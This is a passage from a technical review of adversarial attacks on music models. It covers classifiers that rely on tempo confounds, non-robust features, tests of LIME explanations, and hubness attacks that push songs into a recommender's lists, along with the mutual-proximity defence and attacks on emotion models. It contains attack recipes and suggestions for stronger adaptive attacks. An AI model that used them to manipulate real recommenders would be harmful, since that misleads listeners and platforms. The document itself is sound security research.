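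The main finding still holds, because a quiet perturbation that changes the label proves that the classifier is vulnerable, even if the search that produced it was poor. The weaknesses of the search do matter for claims about which attack is best.

### The argument from confounding

Prinz and colleagues also argue that the classifier must rely on a confounding factor, because the perturbed clips still sound like the same instruments but their labels change. They see "no causal relation" between the instrument in the recording and the label. Two variables are confounded when an experiment cannot separate their effects. The researchers call this reliance a problem of internal validity, which concerns whether an observed link is causal. They see a problem of external validity too, because the results do not carry over to slightly changed sounds.

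The argument continues a line of work by Sturm, who compared music systems to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed able to do arithmetic. Hans tapped out correct answers with a hoof, but he was responding to unconscious movements of the person asking and could not do it blindfolded. Sturm's 2014 post *On horses in MIR* uses "horse" to mean a system that appears to perform a human feat but relies on irrelevant characteristics. Sturm does not mean the term as an insult, since such a system may still be good enough for a particular use.

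Sturm's first tests used filters, which make some frequencies louder and others quieter. In *Two Systems for Automatic Music Genre Recognition* (Sturm, 2012), minor filtering made each system confidently assign the same excerpt to very different genres. Sturm (2014) examined three leading systems in *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"* and concluded that their excellent scores did not come from musical knowledge. Random filters could push such a system's accuracy down to chance or up to 100 per cent. These attacks needed no gradients. The filtering was audible, according to Prinz and Flexer, but listening tests confirmed that it did not change the perceived genre.

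*How music listening programs can be easily fooled* describes another of Sturm's experiments, which reversed the procedure. A program generated random compositions and kept those that a genre system with 82 per cent accuracy classified as perfect examples of a genre. The system confidently accepted ten compositions, one for each genre it could assign, but human listeners could not recognise any of the genres.

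The tempo test also identified the irrelevant characteristic. In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm (2016) studied a neural network that sorted ballroom dance music into seven styles and labelled 190 of 206 test excerpts correctly. Sturm changed the speed of each of the 190 in steps of 1 per cent, without altering its pitch, until the network mislabelled it. Changes of at most 6 per cent reduced accuracy to chance. The same procedure corrected the 16 mistakes and raised accuracy to 100 per cent. Shifting the pitch by up to 16 per cent had little effect.

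Tempo was so informative because the dataset's excerpts came from a website about ballroom dancing, and competition rules fix a narrow tempo range for each dance, such as 120 to 128 beats per minute for the cha-cha and 100 to 108 for the rumba. A simple classifier given only the tempo did far better than chance. It matched the network once Sturm halved or doubled the tempo for certain dances, although that adjustment used the correct labels. When Sturm sped up the cha-cha excerpts by an average of only 3.7 beats per minute, the network classified most of them as tangos.

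Sturm thus showed both that tempo predicts the labels in this dataset and that changing only the tempo changes the answers. Prinz and colleagues have only the second kind of evidence. Their perturbations change the answers, but nobody has identified a property of the original clips that correlates with the labels and that the perturbations alter. The journal article names the perturbation as the confounded variable. That does not fit the definition, because the training and validation clips contained no adversarial perturbations that could have varied with the instrument. The attack also separates the two, since it changes the perturbation while the instrument stays the same.

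The claim that there is no causal relation is also too strong. The classifier labelled 83.5 per cent of the validation clips correctly, and white noise at a similar level changed its accuracy only slightly. Its output evidently depends on something that differs between a gong and a harmonica. The attack shows that the output also depends on details that listeners ignore.

Flexer later took a more careful position. In *A Review of Validity and its Relationship to Music Information Research*, Sturm and Flexer (2023) point out that validity is a property of the conclusions drawn from an experiment, not of the experiment itself. They discuss adversarial examples under construct validity, meaning whether a measurement captures the ability it is supposed to measure. On this view, the attacks cast doubt on the conclusion that a model recognises instruments because it has high accuracy on these clips,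 but not on the accuracy itself.

### Predictive features that people do not perceive

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that successful attacks may instead exploit real information in the data. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can perceive it.

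They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. For two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has done the worst possible:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is useful but non-robust. It helps the model on ordinary data, but an attacker can use it against the model.

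To test this on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image slightly until a network assigned it to a wrong class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the whole new training set looked mislabelled. The researchers trained a new network on it and tested that network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. If the perturbations had been meaningless, accuracy should have been near chance, which is 10 per cent on this collection. It was 63.3 per cent when the wrong classes were chosen at random, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training.

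A harder version gave all images of one class the same wrong label, so a network that learned from their visible content would fail on ordinary photographs. Accuracy on them was still 43.7 per cent. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in normal images of the target class.

If the instrument classifier works in this way, its accuracy would carry over to new clips from the same collection, because they contain the same patterns. But the network would not identify an accordion by what makes it sound like one to a listener. It might use faint traces of the room, the microphone or the file format, if these happen to correlate with the instrument.

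Sturm and Flexer describe a genre recognition system that relied on sound too low for humans to hear, which predicted the labels in its dataset. Ilyas and colleagues would call this sound a useful, non-robust feature, and Sturm would call the system a "horse". The two descriptions assume different purposes for the model. Relying on the inaudible cue is acceptable if the model only has to label more recordings from the same source, but not if it has to work on any recording. In *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, Qin and Lerch (2019) suspect that genre classifiers similarly rely on the exact pitch to which instruments are tuned, which should be irrelevant to genre.

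New test data may not expose such a cue. Sturm and Flexer trained seven simple classifiers on the ballroom recordings, with accuracies between 66 and 72 per cent. Changing the tempo by up to 15 per cent reduced all of them to chance. But the classifiers scored between 62 and 68 per cent on 3,484 recordings collected from the same website more than a decade later, in which the competition rules also linked tempo and dance.

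The explanation by Ilyas and colleagues may not cover every adversarial example. They note that other causes remain possible, and mention perturbations built so that a new network cannot learn anything general from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the non-robust features should be called useful at all.

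Prinz and colleagues' results are consistent with both accounts. The relabelling experiment, which they do not report running, could help decide between them. Researchers would perturb the 599 training clips towards wrong instruments, train a new classifier on them with the wrong labels and test it on unaltered clips. Accuracy well above 12.5 per cent would show that the perturbations carry information about instruments. A result near that level would be harder to interpret, since 599 clips may be too few for a classifier to learn faint patterns.

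### Using known perturbations to check explanations

Methods that explain individual predictions could help show what a classifier relies on, but their explanations are hard to check because researchers rarely know the true reason for a prediction. Researchers therefore tend to accept an explanation that looks sensible. *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (Praher, Prinz and colleagues, 2021) uses adversarial perturbations to get around this. If a perturbation changed the prediction, it is the known cause of the change, and a good explanation should point to it.

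They tested LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a popular method that needs no access to a model's internals, on a convolutional network that detects singing in excerpts of about 1.6 seconds. LIME divides the spectrogram into 20 segments, five in time by four in frequency. It makes 8,192 copies with random segments blanked out, runs the model on each and fits a weighted sum that predicts the model's output from which segments are present. The segments with the largest weights form the explanation.

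Praher and colleagues first drew simple shapes on spectrograms without singing until the network classified them as singing, and LIME correctly highlighted the drawings. They then used the Carlini–Wagner attack, once on the waveform and once directly on the spectrogram. For each attacked excerpt, they took the three segments that LIME ranked highest and added only the perturbation in those segments to the original excerpt. If those segments had caused the change in label, the label should have flipped again, but it did so in only 21 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the attack and the direction of the change.

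The perturbations were spread over the whole spectrogram, which could have been part of the difficulty. Even so, choosing the segments where the perturbation was strongest flipped more labels than LIME's choices did, for almost every number of segments. The researchers then selected excerpts in which perturbing a single segment was enough to change the label. LIME identified the right segment in fewer than half of them. Its fidelity score, which measures how well the weighted sum matches the model, was hardly higher for correct explanations than for wrong ones, so a user could not rely on it to tell them apart.

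The test may be somewhat unfair to LIME. The perturbation explains why the answer changed, whereas LIME is meant to explain the whole answer, which also depends on the unaltered music. LIME also blanks out a segment instead of restoring its original content, which can affect the output differently. These differences weaken the tests with many perturbed segments more than the test with one, where the answer would have been the opposite without the change to that segment. Still, a method that misses a known cause this often is unreliable for finding the confounding factor behind a classifier's mistakes.

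An attacker can also target the explanation of a model's answer. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, attacked three networks that distinguish synthetic songs from real ones. Their perturbations shifted the regions that two other explanation methods highlighted. One penalty discouraged changes to the network's answer, and another applied wherever the perturbation exceeded an estimate of what the music would mask. The hardest network to manipulate was one built specifically to detect synthetic music. In tests on 100 recordings, automatic measures of sound quality mostly stayed high, but the researchers report no listening tests.

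## Music recommendation: making a song appear in more lists, and a defence

In 2001, the Austrian public radio station FM4 launched the Soundpark, a website where artists upload their music and anyone can download it for free. New tracks appeared on the front page, and older ones became hard to find. The community was too small to base recommendations on listening histories, so Gasser and Flexer built the recommender described in *FM4 Soundpark* (2009), which uses only the audio. It shows the five most similar-sounding songs next to each song. After the recommender launched in May 2008, the median number of different tracks that users downloaded per day rose from 338 to 593.

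Prinz and colleagues attacked this recommender in the second half of their 2021 article. The recommender has no labels to change, so the attacker tries to make a song appear in as many other songs' lists as possible.

### A distance without trained weights

The recommender contains no neural network. It takes the middle two minutes of a song, about 2.6 million samples, and cuts them into overlapping windows of 1,024 samples (46 milliseconds). For each window it computes a mel spectrum in decibels, much as the instrument classifier's front end does. It then uses a cosine transform to express the spectrum as a sum of smooth waves and keeps the first 20 coefficients, called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). These retain the broad outline of the spectrum, which is closely related to timbre, and drop the fine detail.

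Two minutes of music yield about 5,200 windows with 20 numbers each. The recommender summarises them with a single 20-dimensional Gaussian distribution, whose mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ contain 230 separate numbers per song. These numbers don't depend on the order of the windows, so the summary holds almost nothing about melody or song structure.

The distance between songs p and q is the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For these Gaussians it simplifies to

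D(p, q) = ¼ · [ Tr(Σp⁻¹Σq) + Tr(Σq⁻¹Σp) + (μp − μq)ᵀ(Σp⁻¹ + Σq⁻¹)(μp − μq) − 40 ]

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two songs with identical Gaussians have a distance of zero. If two songs have the same covariance, and the mean of each of 20 uncorrelated coefficients differs by one standard deviation, the distance is 10. If the means differ by two standard deviations, it is 40.

None of this needs training, since fitting the Gaussian only means calculating averages and covariances. Every step up to the distance is differentiable all the same, so an attacker can compute how D changes with each of the 2.6 million samples. The final step is the exception. Let τ(y) be the distance from song y to its current fifth neighbour. The number of lists in which song x appears is then

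O(x) = number of songs y with D(x, y) < τ(y)

This count, called the k-occurrence (here k = 5), changes only in whole numbers, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker therefore needs a smoother function to optimise.

### Hubs, and songs that no list contains

Every list has five places, so the average song appears in exactly five lists, but the distribution is very uneven. In *Mutual proximity graphs for improved reachability in music recommendation*, Flexer and Stevens (2017) analysed 7,665 Soundpark songs and found 291 hubs, which they define as songs in more than 25 lists. The largest hub appeared in 419 lists, while 2,661 songs, over a third of the catalogue, appeared in none.

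They also simulated 100,000 listening sessions in which a user starts at a random song and follows random recommendations, visiting up to 20 songs. More than 57 per cent of the songs visited were hubs, although hubs made up only 3.8 per cent of the catalogue.

Flexer, Gasser and Schnitzer (2010), in *Limitations of interactive music recommendation based on audio content*, describe hubs as songs that are very similar to many others by the computed distance but have no meaningful similarity to them for a listener. Their server logs show that users played songs 432,808 times in 134 days, and three songs received almost a fifth of those plays. Users could also reach any song through an alphabetical list, so the logs do not show how many of these plays came from the recommender.

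The cause lies in the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. For ordinary squared distances, the average from a point x to all points in a collection is

‖x − c‖² + V

where c is the centre of the collection and V is the average squared distance of its points from c. A point near the centre is therefore closer to the others on average. This matters little in two dimensions, where most points have some neighbours much closer than the centre. As the number of dimensions grows, all distances become more nearly equal, and a small advantage is enough to put the central point in many lists. Points far from the centre end up in none. KL divergence is not an ordinary distance, but the Soundpark figures show the same pattern.

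### Moving a song towards a hub

Prinz and colleagues used this weakness as the basis of their attack. A hub is already close to very many songs, so a song that moves close enough to the hub should enter many of the same lists. They kept the Carlini–Wagner objective and replaced its classification loss with the distance to a hub t, weighted by α:

minimise ‖δ‖² + α · D(x + δ, t)

For each song, the attack chose the nearest hub. Choosing a random hub or the largest one instead gave no significant improvement in preliminary tests.

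The perturbed song does not have to reach its target. The attack ran for at most 500 iterations. Every ten iterations, it counted how many lists the song would now enter, and it stopped once that number exceeded a threshold. The researchers ran the attack on 15,750 songs with five thresholds. The threshold also determined which songs could serve as targets.

| Threshold (lists) | Songs above it before the attack | Songs promoted above it | Share of catalogue promoted | Average SNR | Average lists per promoted song |
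|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 644 | 6,381 | 40.5% | 39.1 dB | 48.5 |
| 50 | 203 | 4,313 | 27.4% | 38.8 dB | 85.3 |
| 75 | 83 | 3,080 | 19.6% | 38.8 dB | 119.6 |
| 100 | 32 | 2,357 | 15.0% | 38.7 dB | 153.1 |
| 125 | 14 | 2,244 | 14.2% | 38.5 dB | 183.0 |

At 39 dB, the perturbation's amplitude is about 1.1 per cent of the music's. Judging by the listening examples, it is often inaudible, as with the instruments, though it can be heard in quiet passages.

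Many songs that did not become hubs also appeared in more lists after the attack. With the threshold at 25, the attack raised the count for 92.9 per cent of songs that started in 1 to 25 lists, and for 91.9 per cent of those that started in none. Some of these gains were small, but appearing in even one list lets users come across a song they could otherwise find only by looking for it.

The 40.5 per cent is what a single attacker can expect if everyone else's songs stay unchanged. If all those artists used the attack at once, they would compete for the same places. The 15,750 lists have 78,750 places in total, but 6,381 songs with 48.5 appearances each would need more than 309,000. At most 3,028 songs could exceed 25 appearances at the same time.

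The article reports a white-noise control for the instrument classifier but not for the recommender. Faint noise can noticeably change the decibel values of quiet passages, and therefore the Gaussian, so some songs might appear in more lists because of untargeted noise. The researchers also measured appearances in lists, not plays. Given the simulated sessions, more plays are likely to follow, but no listeners took part in the experiment.

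### What the attacker has to know

The attacker must be allowed to upload a song and must know both the recommender and its catalogue. The catalogue is needed to find the hubs and to count how many lists a perturbed song would appear in. Prinz and colleagues call these requirements considerable.

These requirements were easier to meet on the Soundpark than they would be elsewhere. Gasser and Flexer had published the method, and every track was free to download. Automatic crawlers had copied every song in the database, so Flexer and colleagues had to remove the crawlers' traces from their logs. An editor reviewed each upload before publication, but had little chance of noticing a perturbation at 39 dB while listening for unsuitable material.

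Around 2009, artists also added 10 to 15 tracks a day to the catalogue and removed others, so the number of lists a promoted song appeared in would have changed after the upload. A large commercial service is much harder to attack, since outsiders know neither its distance measure nor the features of all its songs. Prinz and colleagues suggest that an attacker could probe a recommender to find songs it recommends often and use those as targets, but they leave this to future work.

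### A defence that uses both songs' points of view

A hub relationship is usually one-sided. The hub is among the nearest songs to y, but y is nowhere near the top of the hub's own ranking, because the hub has so many other close neighbours. Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2011), in *Using Mutual Proximity to Improve Content-Based Audio Similarity*, proposed a rescaling that counts two songs as close only if each is close from the other's point of view. Counted over n other songs j, mutual proximity is

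MP(x, y) = ( number of songs j with D(x, j) > D(x, y) and D(y, j) > D(x, y) ) / n

The mutual proximity of two songs x and y is the share of songs that are farther from x than y is and also farther from y than x is. The recommender then lists the five songs with the highest mutual proximity instead of the five with the smallest distance. The 2011 version fits a bell curve to each song's distances and multiplies two probabilities, while Flexer and Stevens count songs directly.

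Suppose song A is at distance 10 from a hub H and 12 from an ordinary song B. The invented distances to eight other songs are as follows.

| Distance from | Song 1 | Song 2 | Song 3 | Song 4 | Song 5 | Song 6 | Song 7 | Song 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 15 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 18 | 21 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 24 |
| H | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |

H is 10 away from A and B is 12 away, so H comes before B in A's list when songs are ranked by plain distance. All eight songs are more than 10 away from A, but only song 8 is more than 10 away from H, so MP(A, H) = 1/8 = 0.125. All eight songs are also more than 12 away from A, and songs 3 to 8 are more than 12 away from B, so MP(A, B) = 6/8 = 0.75, which puts B ahead of H when songs are ranked by MP.

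The formula also limits what an attacker can gain. MP(x, y) cannot exceed the share of songs that are farther from x than y is. In a catalogue of 5,000, a perturbed song can have a mutual proximity above 0.99 with at most about 50 others, however central its position. Moving it closer to every song at once does not help, because this limit depends only on the order of the other songs by distance from it. The number of lists it can enter depends on the score needed for fifth place in each.

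Mutual proximity was designed to improve recommendations, and it does so even when nobody is attacking the system. On the 7,665 songs, it reduced the number of hubs from 291 to 2, and the largest hub went from appearing in 419 lists to 30. The share of songs that appeared in at least one list rose from 65.3 to 91.6 per cent. Schnitzer and colleagues found that, across eight music collections, mutual proximity raised the share of songs whose nearest neighbour had the same genre by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

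Flexer and Stevens also tested a stricter rule, which keeps a recommendation only if each song is among the other's five nearest. This guarantees that no song appears in more than five lists, whatever an attacker does to it. But the rule left 4,566 of the 7,665 songs in no list, which defeats the purpose of a recommender.

### Three attacks that took the defence into account

In *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer tested mutual proximity as a defence on 5,000 Soundpark songs. They first applied it to songs that the original attack had already turned into hubs, and 99.4 per cent of them stopped being hubs. This was the easier test, because the attack was designed for a system without the defence.

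A harder test of the defence requires an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence. Hoedt and colleagues built three. The first still minimises the KL divergence to a hub, but it has to succeed in the defended system. The second replaces the divergence in its objective with mutual proximity. The third does the same and drops the penalty on the perturbation's energy.

| System | What the attack optimises | Clipping bound ε | Step size η | Weight α | Songs promoted |
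|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | KL divergence and perturbation energy | 0.1 | 0.001 | 25 | 44.1% |
| Defended | KL divergence and perturbation energy | 1.0 | 0.001 | 25 | 2.5% |
| Defended | Mutual proximity and perturbation energy | 1.0 | 0.0005 | 100 | 0.4% |
| Defended | Mutual proximity only | 1.0 | 0.0005 | none | 5.7% |

Attacks succeeded less often against the defended recommender than against the undefended one. The perturbations that did succeed were also louder, with a lower average SNR, so the sound quality was poorer.

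The order of the last three results is odd. An attack that optimises the quantity the recommender uses should do at least as well as one that optimises the old distance, yet it promoted 0.4 per cent of songs, compared with 2.5 per cent for the other. The settings may account for some of the gap, since the less successful attack took steps half as large and weighted its two terms differently. The way it approximates mutual proximity may also contribute.

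Mutual proximity is a count, so, like the k-occurrence, it has no useful gradient. Hoedt and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no comparisons with a smooth approximation, a clipped hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1. The slope of tanh at z is 1 − tanh²(z), which is 1 at z = 0, about 0.01 at z = 3 and less than 0.00000001 at z = 10. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in deep learning, tanh(10) rounds to exactly 1, so the computed slope is zero. The slope is also zero wherever the clipping takes effect.

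Whether this matters depends on the size of the distances. If twenty uncorrelated coefficients each differ by one or two standard deviations, the distance is 10 to 40. Gasser and Flexer divided the distances by 100 inside an exponential to compress them for a map of the catalogue, which suggests that typical values are much larger than 1. If two distances commonly differ by 10 or more, most comparisons contribute no gradient, and only songs that are almost tied affect the search. The energy penalty then dominates and pulls the perturbation back towards zero.

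This account is an inference from the formula and the settings, not a finding of the 2022 paper. It fits the jump from 0.4 to 5.7 per cent when the penalty is removed, because even a very weak gradient can then direct the search. But removing the penalty also allows louder perturbations, which could explain the jump on its own. Measuring how often the gradient of the mutual proximity term is zero would help decide between the two explanations. If gradients vanish, the low success rates are partly due to gradient masking.

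As in the unlimited test of the genre networks, the third attack's failures look more like failures of the search than proof of robustness. The attack failed for 94 per cent of the 5,000 songs, even though a clipping bound of 1.0 would let it turn almost any song into a near copy of one that it did promote. Such a copy would be useless to an artist, who wants people to hear the original song, so the share of songs promoted at a fixed, high SNR would be more informative than the share promoted with a perturbation of any volume.

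Attacks on nearest-neighbour classifiers face the same problem, and earlier papers on them had already used better stand-ins. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve like tanh, with adjustable steepness. A steeper curve follows the true rule more closely but gives useful gradients over a narrower range of distances. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) replaces the sigmoid with a function that is zero for negative values and rises linearly for positive ones, so it never levels off for large values. It also updates the distance to the k-th neighbour during the attack, because that distance changes as the input moves.

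The same ideas would make a stronger test of the recommender. An attacker could divide all differences by a typical distance before applying tanh, or start from the perturbation found by the KL attack and refine it with mutual proximity. Even the second attack optimises mutual proximity to only one song, whereas the recommender's weakness is measured by the total number of lists in which a song appears. An attacker could instead optimise a smooth version of that total directly.

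Mutual proximity very probably makes the recommender harder to manipulate. It removes nearly all natural hubs, and its formula limits how many songs can be close to any one song. The evidence for an attack success rate below 6 per cent is weaker, because that figure comes from three attacks, each tested with only one set of parameters.

### Hubs in newer retrieval systems

Current systems usually compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes for each item. Hubs also occur among embeddings, and *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) shows how to create them without knowing the catalogue. The attacker needs the network and about 100 typical search queries. The attack averages the queries' embeddings and perturbs an image or a sound until its embedding is close to that average.

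In a text search over 816 clips of general sounds, not a music catalogue, one altered clip came first for 52 or 58 per cent of all queries, depending on the network. The clipping bound of 0.05 was loose. If a perturbation reached it at every sample, a recording with an RMS level of 0.1 would have an SNR of only 6 dB.

Zhang and colleagues criticise the earlier music attack for assuming access to natural hubs and for not working with neural networks. The first objection is fair, but the second applies only to the attack as published. An attacker could replace the KL divergence with a distance between embeddings and still move a song towards a hub.

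They also tested a defence based on an idea similar to mutual proximity, which lowers the score of any item that is close to too many queries from a stored sample. In an image search, it reduced the share of queries for which a planted hub came first from 85.1 per cent to zero. Against hubs aimed at one group of related queries, the share fell only from 100 to 95.3 per cent. Such a hub is close to few of the stored queries, so the defence does little to lower its score.

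Another approach is to look for planted hubs and remove them. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) does this for databases from which language models retrieve text and other material. It found 90 per cent of planted hubs while flagging 0.2 per cent of items. A detector that relies on the number of appearances would work less well on the undefended Soundpark, where promoted songs averaged 48.5 appearances at the lowest threshold and 203 unaltered songs already had more than 50.

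An artist might want a song to appear only in the lists of a few popular songs. The three most-played songs in the 2009 logs received almost a fifth of all plays, so places in their lists could be worth more than places in the lists of 30 obscure songs. A song that gained only those three places would not be a hub, so the attack would count as a failure in the 2022 experiments. Mutual proximity also offers less protection against this attack, because a song can easily be a close mutual neighbour of three others.

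## Emotion recognition and source separation: attacks on models without class labels

Some music models return neither a label nor a list. An emotion model rates how tense or tender a piece sounds, and a source separation model splits a finished song into vocals, drums and other parts. Predicting continuous values like these is called regression. An attacker can't flip a label here, and instead tries to make the output as wrong as possible:

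maximise E( f(x + δ), r ) over all allowed δ

E measures the error relative to the reference output r. Almost any perturbation changes the output a little, so an attack's success is a matter of degree. An evaluator has to choose E, r, and how much error counts as a failure.

Whether an attack appears successful can depend on the reference used to measure the change. Suppose listeners rate the tension of a piece at 0.50 and the model predicts 0.60. A perturbation that moves the prediction to 0.40 changes the output by 0.20 but leaves the error relative to the listeners' rating at 0.10. The attack on emotion models described below uses human ratings as the reference, while the attack on separation models uses the model's own output for the original recording.

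### Rating the emotion in film music

Hoedt and colleagues wanted to know whether interpretable models are harder to attack. They used models from *Towards Explainable Music Emotion Recognition* (Chowdhury, Vall and colleagues, 2019), which describes networks whose ratings can be explained in musical terms.

The recordings are 360 excerpts, about 17 seconds long on average, from 110 film soundtracks. Experts rated each one for anger, fear, happiness, sadness and tenderness, and for valence (how pleasant the emotion is), energy and tension. The ratings run from 1 to 7.83. Chowdhury and colleagues multiplied them by 0.1. The ratings that Hoedt and colleagues plot also lie between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.10 in their results is probably about one point on the original scale.

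All the networks take in ten seconds of music as a logarithmic spectrogram. The direct model is a convolutional network that goes straight from the spectrogram to the eight ratings. The interpretable model first reduces everything to seven numbers, a bottleneck. Training pushes each number towards musicians' ratings of one quality: melodiousness, articulation, rhythmic stability, rhythmic complexity, dissonance, tonal stability or modality (how major or minor the music sounds). To collect these ratings, researchers had asked people to compare excerpts, for instance by saying which would be easier to march to. Each emotion is then a weighted sum of the seven qualities q:

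emotion j = bⱼ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢ · qᵢ

A user can see from this sum how much dissonance, for example, contributed to a high fear rating. But the explanation is only as good as the seven numbers. In the original version of this model, their correlation with the musicians' ratings ranged from 0.79 for articulation to 0.34 for rhythmic stability.

Hoedt and colleagues also trained a model with the same bottleneck but without the musicians' ratings, so its seven numbers can stand for anything. If the bottleneck alone made a network robust, this model would be robust too.

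Finally, they made adversarially trained versions of the direct model and of the model with the untrained bottleneck. In every fifth pass through the data, they trained on each batch of clean excerpts and then on a perturbed copy computed with up to 50 attack iterations. If every attack used all 50, this would take about 11 times as many gradient computations as ordinary training for the same number of passes.

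| Model | Correlation with human ratings | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Untrained bottleneck | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Interpretable bottleneck | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Direct, adversarially trained | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Untrained bottleneck, adversarially trained | 0.66 | 0.10 |

These scores are for unaltered test excerpts, averaged over ten training runs. The correlations are also averaged over the eight emotions. Chowdhury and colleagues had found nearly the same correlation for the direct model (0.76) and the interpretable one (0.75). Here the interpretable model's correlation is 0.06 lower than the direct model's. Adversarial training lowers the direct model's correlation by about as much.

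### How the attack searches

The attack increases the mean squared error between the eight outputs and the human ratings. Its gradient shows where the effort goes:

∇L = (2/8) · Σⱼ (fⱼ − yⱼ) · ∇fⱼ

Here fⱼ is the model's rating for emotion j and yⱼ is the human rating. The attack pushes each model rating further from the human one, and larger errors get more weight. If the error is 0.10 for tension and 0.02 for anger, tension counts five times as much. Once one error starts to grow much faster than the others, it dominates the following steps.

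The attack could stop before its 1,000 iterations were up only if the average correlation fell to −1, which hardly ever happens. Because the step size (0.002) is twice the clipping bound (0.001), the update simplifies to

δₖ₊₁ = ε · sign( ∇L at x + δₖ )

wherever the gradient is not zero. Each iteration is thus a fast gradient sign step from the original input, using the gradient at the previous perturbation. The search jumps between extreme values and can get stuck in a loop. If the gradient at pattern A points to pattern B, and the gradient at B points back to A, the remaining iterations find nothing new. The method as published also returns the last perturbation, which may not be the most harmful one.

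Hoedt and colleagues chose the large step by searching over settings on the validation data for one that combined a high error with a low correlation. The same settings may still suit some models better than others. Running the attack again with steps of, say, 0.0001 and keeping the worst perturbation for each excerpt would show whether the ranking of the models holds.

The adversarially trained models had an advantage in this test, because they had trained against a version of the same attack with fewer iterations. They may have learned to resist these extreme patterns in particular.

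### The interpretable model came close to adversarial training

Hoedt and colleagues measured robustness as the rise in mean absolute error:

ΔMAE = MAE after the attack − MAE before the attack

The direct model and the one with the untrained bottleneck had the highest median rises and varied most between training runs. Adversarial training clearly reduced the rise for both, whereas the training Kereliuk and colleagues tried in 2015 had hardly helped. The interpretable model was almost as robust as the adversarially trained models, although it had not been trained on perturbed excerpts. In preliminary experiments, adversarial training made it more robust but lowered its scores on clean excerpts more than it lowered theirs.

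The paper plots these rises without giving numbers, so it is hard to judge how harmful the remaining errors are. An average rise of 0.02, probably a fifth of a point on the original scale, would matter little to a user, but a rise of 0.50 would make the ratings useless.

Extreme outputs also make the average error harder to interpret. Nothing keeps the outputs of these networks between 0 and 1, and some perturbations pushed predictions far outside that range. A single prediction of 5 can add more to the average error than many wrong but plausible ratings. Users could clip impossible ratings to the valid range, and recomputing the errors after clipping would separate models that give misleading ratings from models that give obviously broken ones.

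The interpretable model's advantage also differed between emotions. The attack moved the untrained-bottleneck model's predictions much further than the interpretable model's for tension and tenderness, but the two models' predictions under attack looked more alike for anger and energy.

### Why musical qualities might help

Interpretability might help a network resist attacks by encouraging it to use what people can hear. Ilyas and colleagues argue that attacks exploit patterns that predict the right answer but that people do not perceive. A network that has to estimate dissonance and melodiousness may rely less on such patterns. But its training does not prevent it from estimating dissonance from inaudible details of the recording, so the bottleneck could be as fragile as any other layer.

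The number of ratings is another possible cause. The interpretable model learned from 15 human ratings per excerpt, while the others learned from eight. Extra targets can keep a network from fitting accidental details of a small dataset, even if they mean nothing to a musician. Comparison with the untrained-bottleneck model cannot test this explanation, because that model had no extra targets. A better control would train the bottleneck on seven other properties of the recordings that have no obvious musical meaning.

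Researchers could also examine the bottleneck during an attack. Each emotion rating is a weighted sum of the seven qualities, so they could calculate exactly which qualities caused a rating to change. If a faint perturbation sharply raised the "dissonance" value, both the model's rating and its explanation would be wrong.

Hoedt and colleagues point out that the interpretable model avoids the computation that adversarial training requires. However, it needs musicians' ratings, which already existed for these 360 excerpts but would be expensive to collect for a new dataset.

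### One task and about 36 test excerpts

The test set held about 36 of the 360 excerpts. Hoedt and colleagues trained every model ten times from different random starting weights but split the excerpts the same way each time. They report highly significant differences between the interpretable model and both ordinary models, with t(359) = 13.04 for the direct model and 12.10 for the untrained bottleneck.

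The 359 degrees of freedom show that the test treated 36 excerpts in ten runs as 360 independent comparisons. They are not independent, because each excerpt appears ten times and each trained network 36 times. If each excerpt gave nearly the same difference in every run, there would effectively be only 36 comparisons, and the t value would drop from 13.04 to about 4, which is still significant. If the differences arose mainly between runs, there would effectively be only ten comparisons, and t would be about 2, which is not significant at the paper's threshold. The correct value lies somewhere between about 2 and 13. The number of runs matters because the ordinary models varied considerably from run to run.

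The choice of excerpts may matter even more. When Hoedt and colleagues used the varying data splits of the original study, the direct model's correlation had a standard deviation of 0.07 across runs, compared with 0.02 for their fixed split. They did not repeat the attack on other splits. The excerpts come from 110 soundtracks, with more than three per soundtrack on average, so unless the split kept each film together, some test excerpts share a composer and a recording session with training excerpts.

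The interpretable model is probably more robust to this attack on these excerpts. Hoedt and colleagues note that one model design and one task provide too little evidence to establish a general link between interpretability and robustness.

### Was the waveform attacked?

The paper does not state explicitly whether it adds the perturbation to the waveform or the spectrogram. The spectrogram is more likely, because the paper defines x as the model's input and describes that input as a logarithmic spectrogram.

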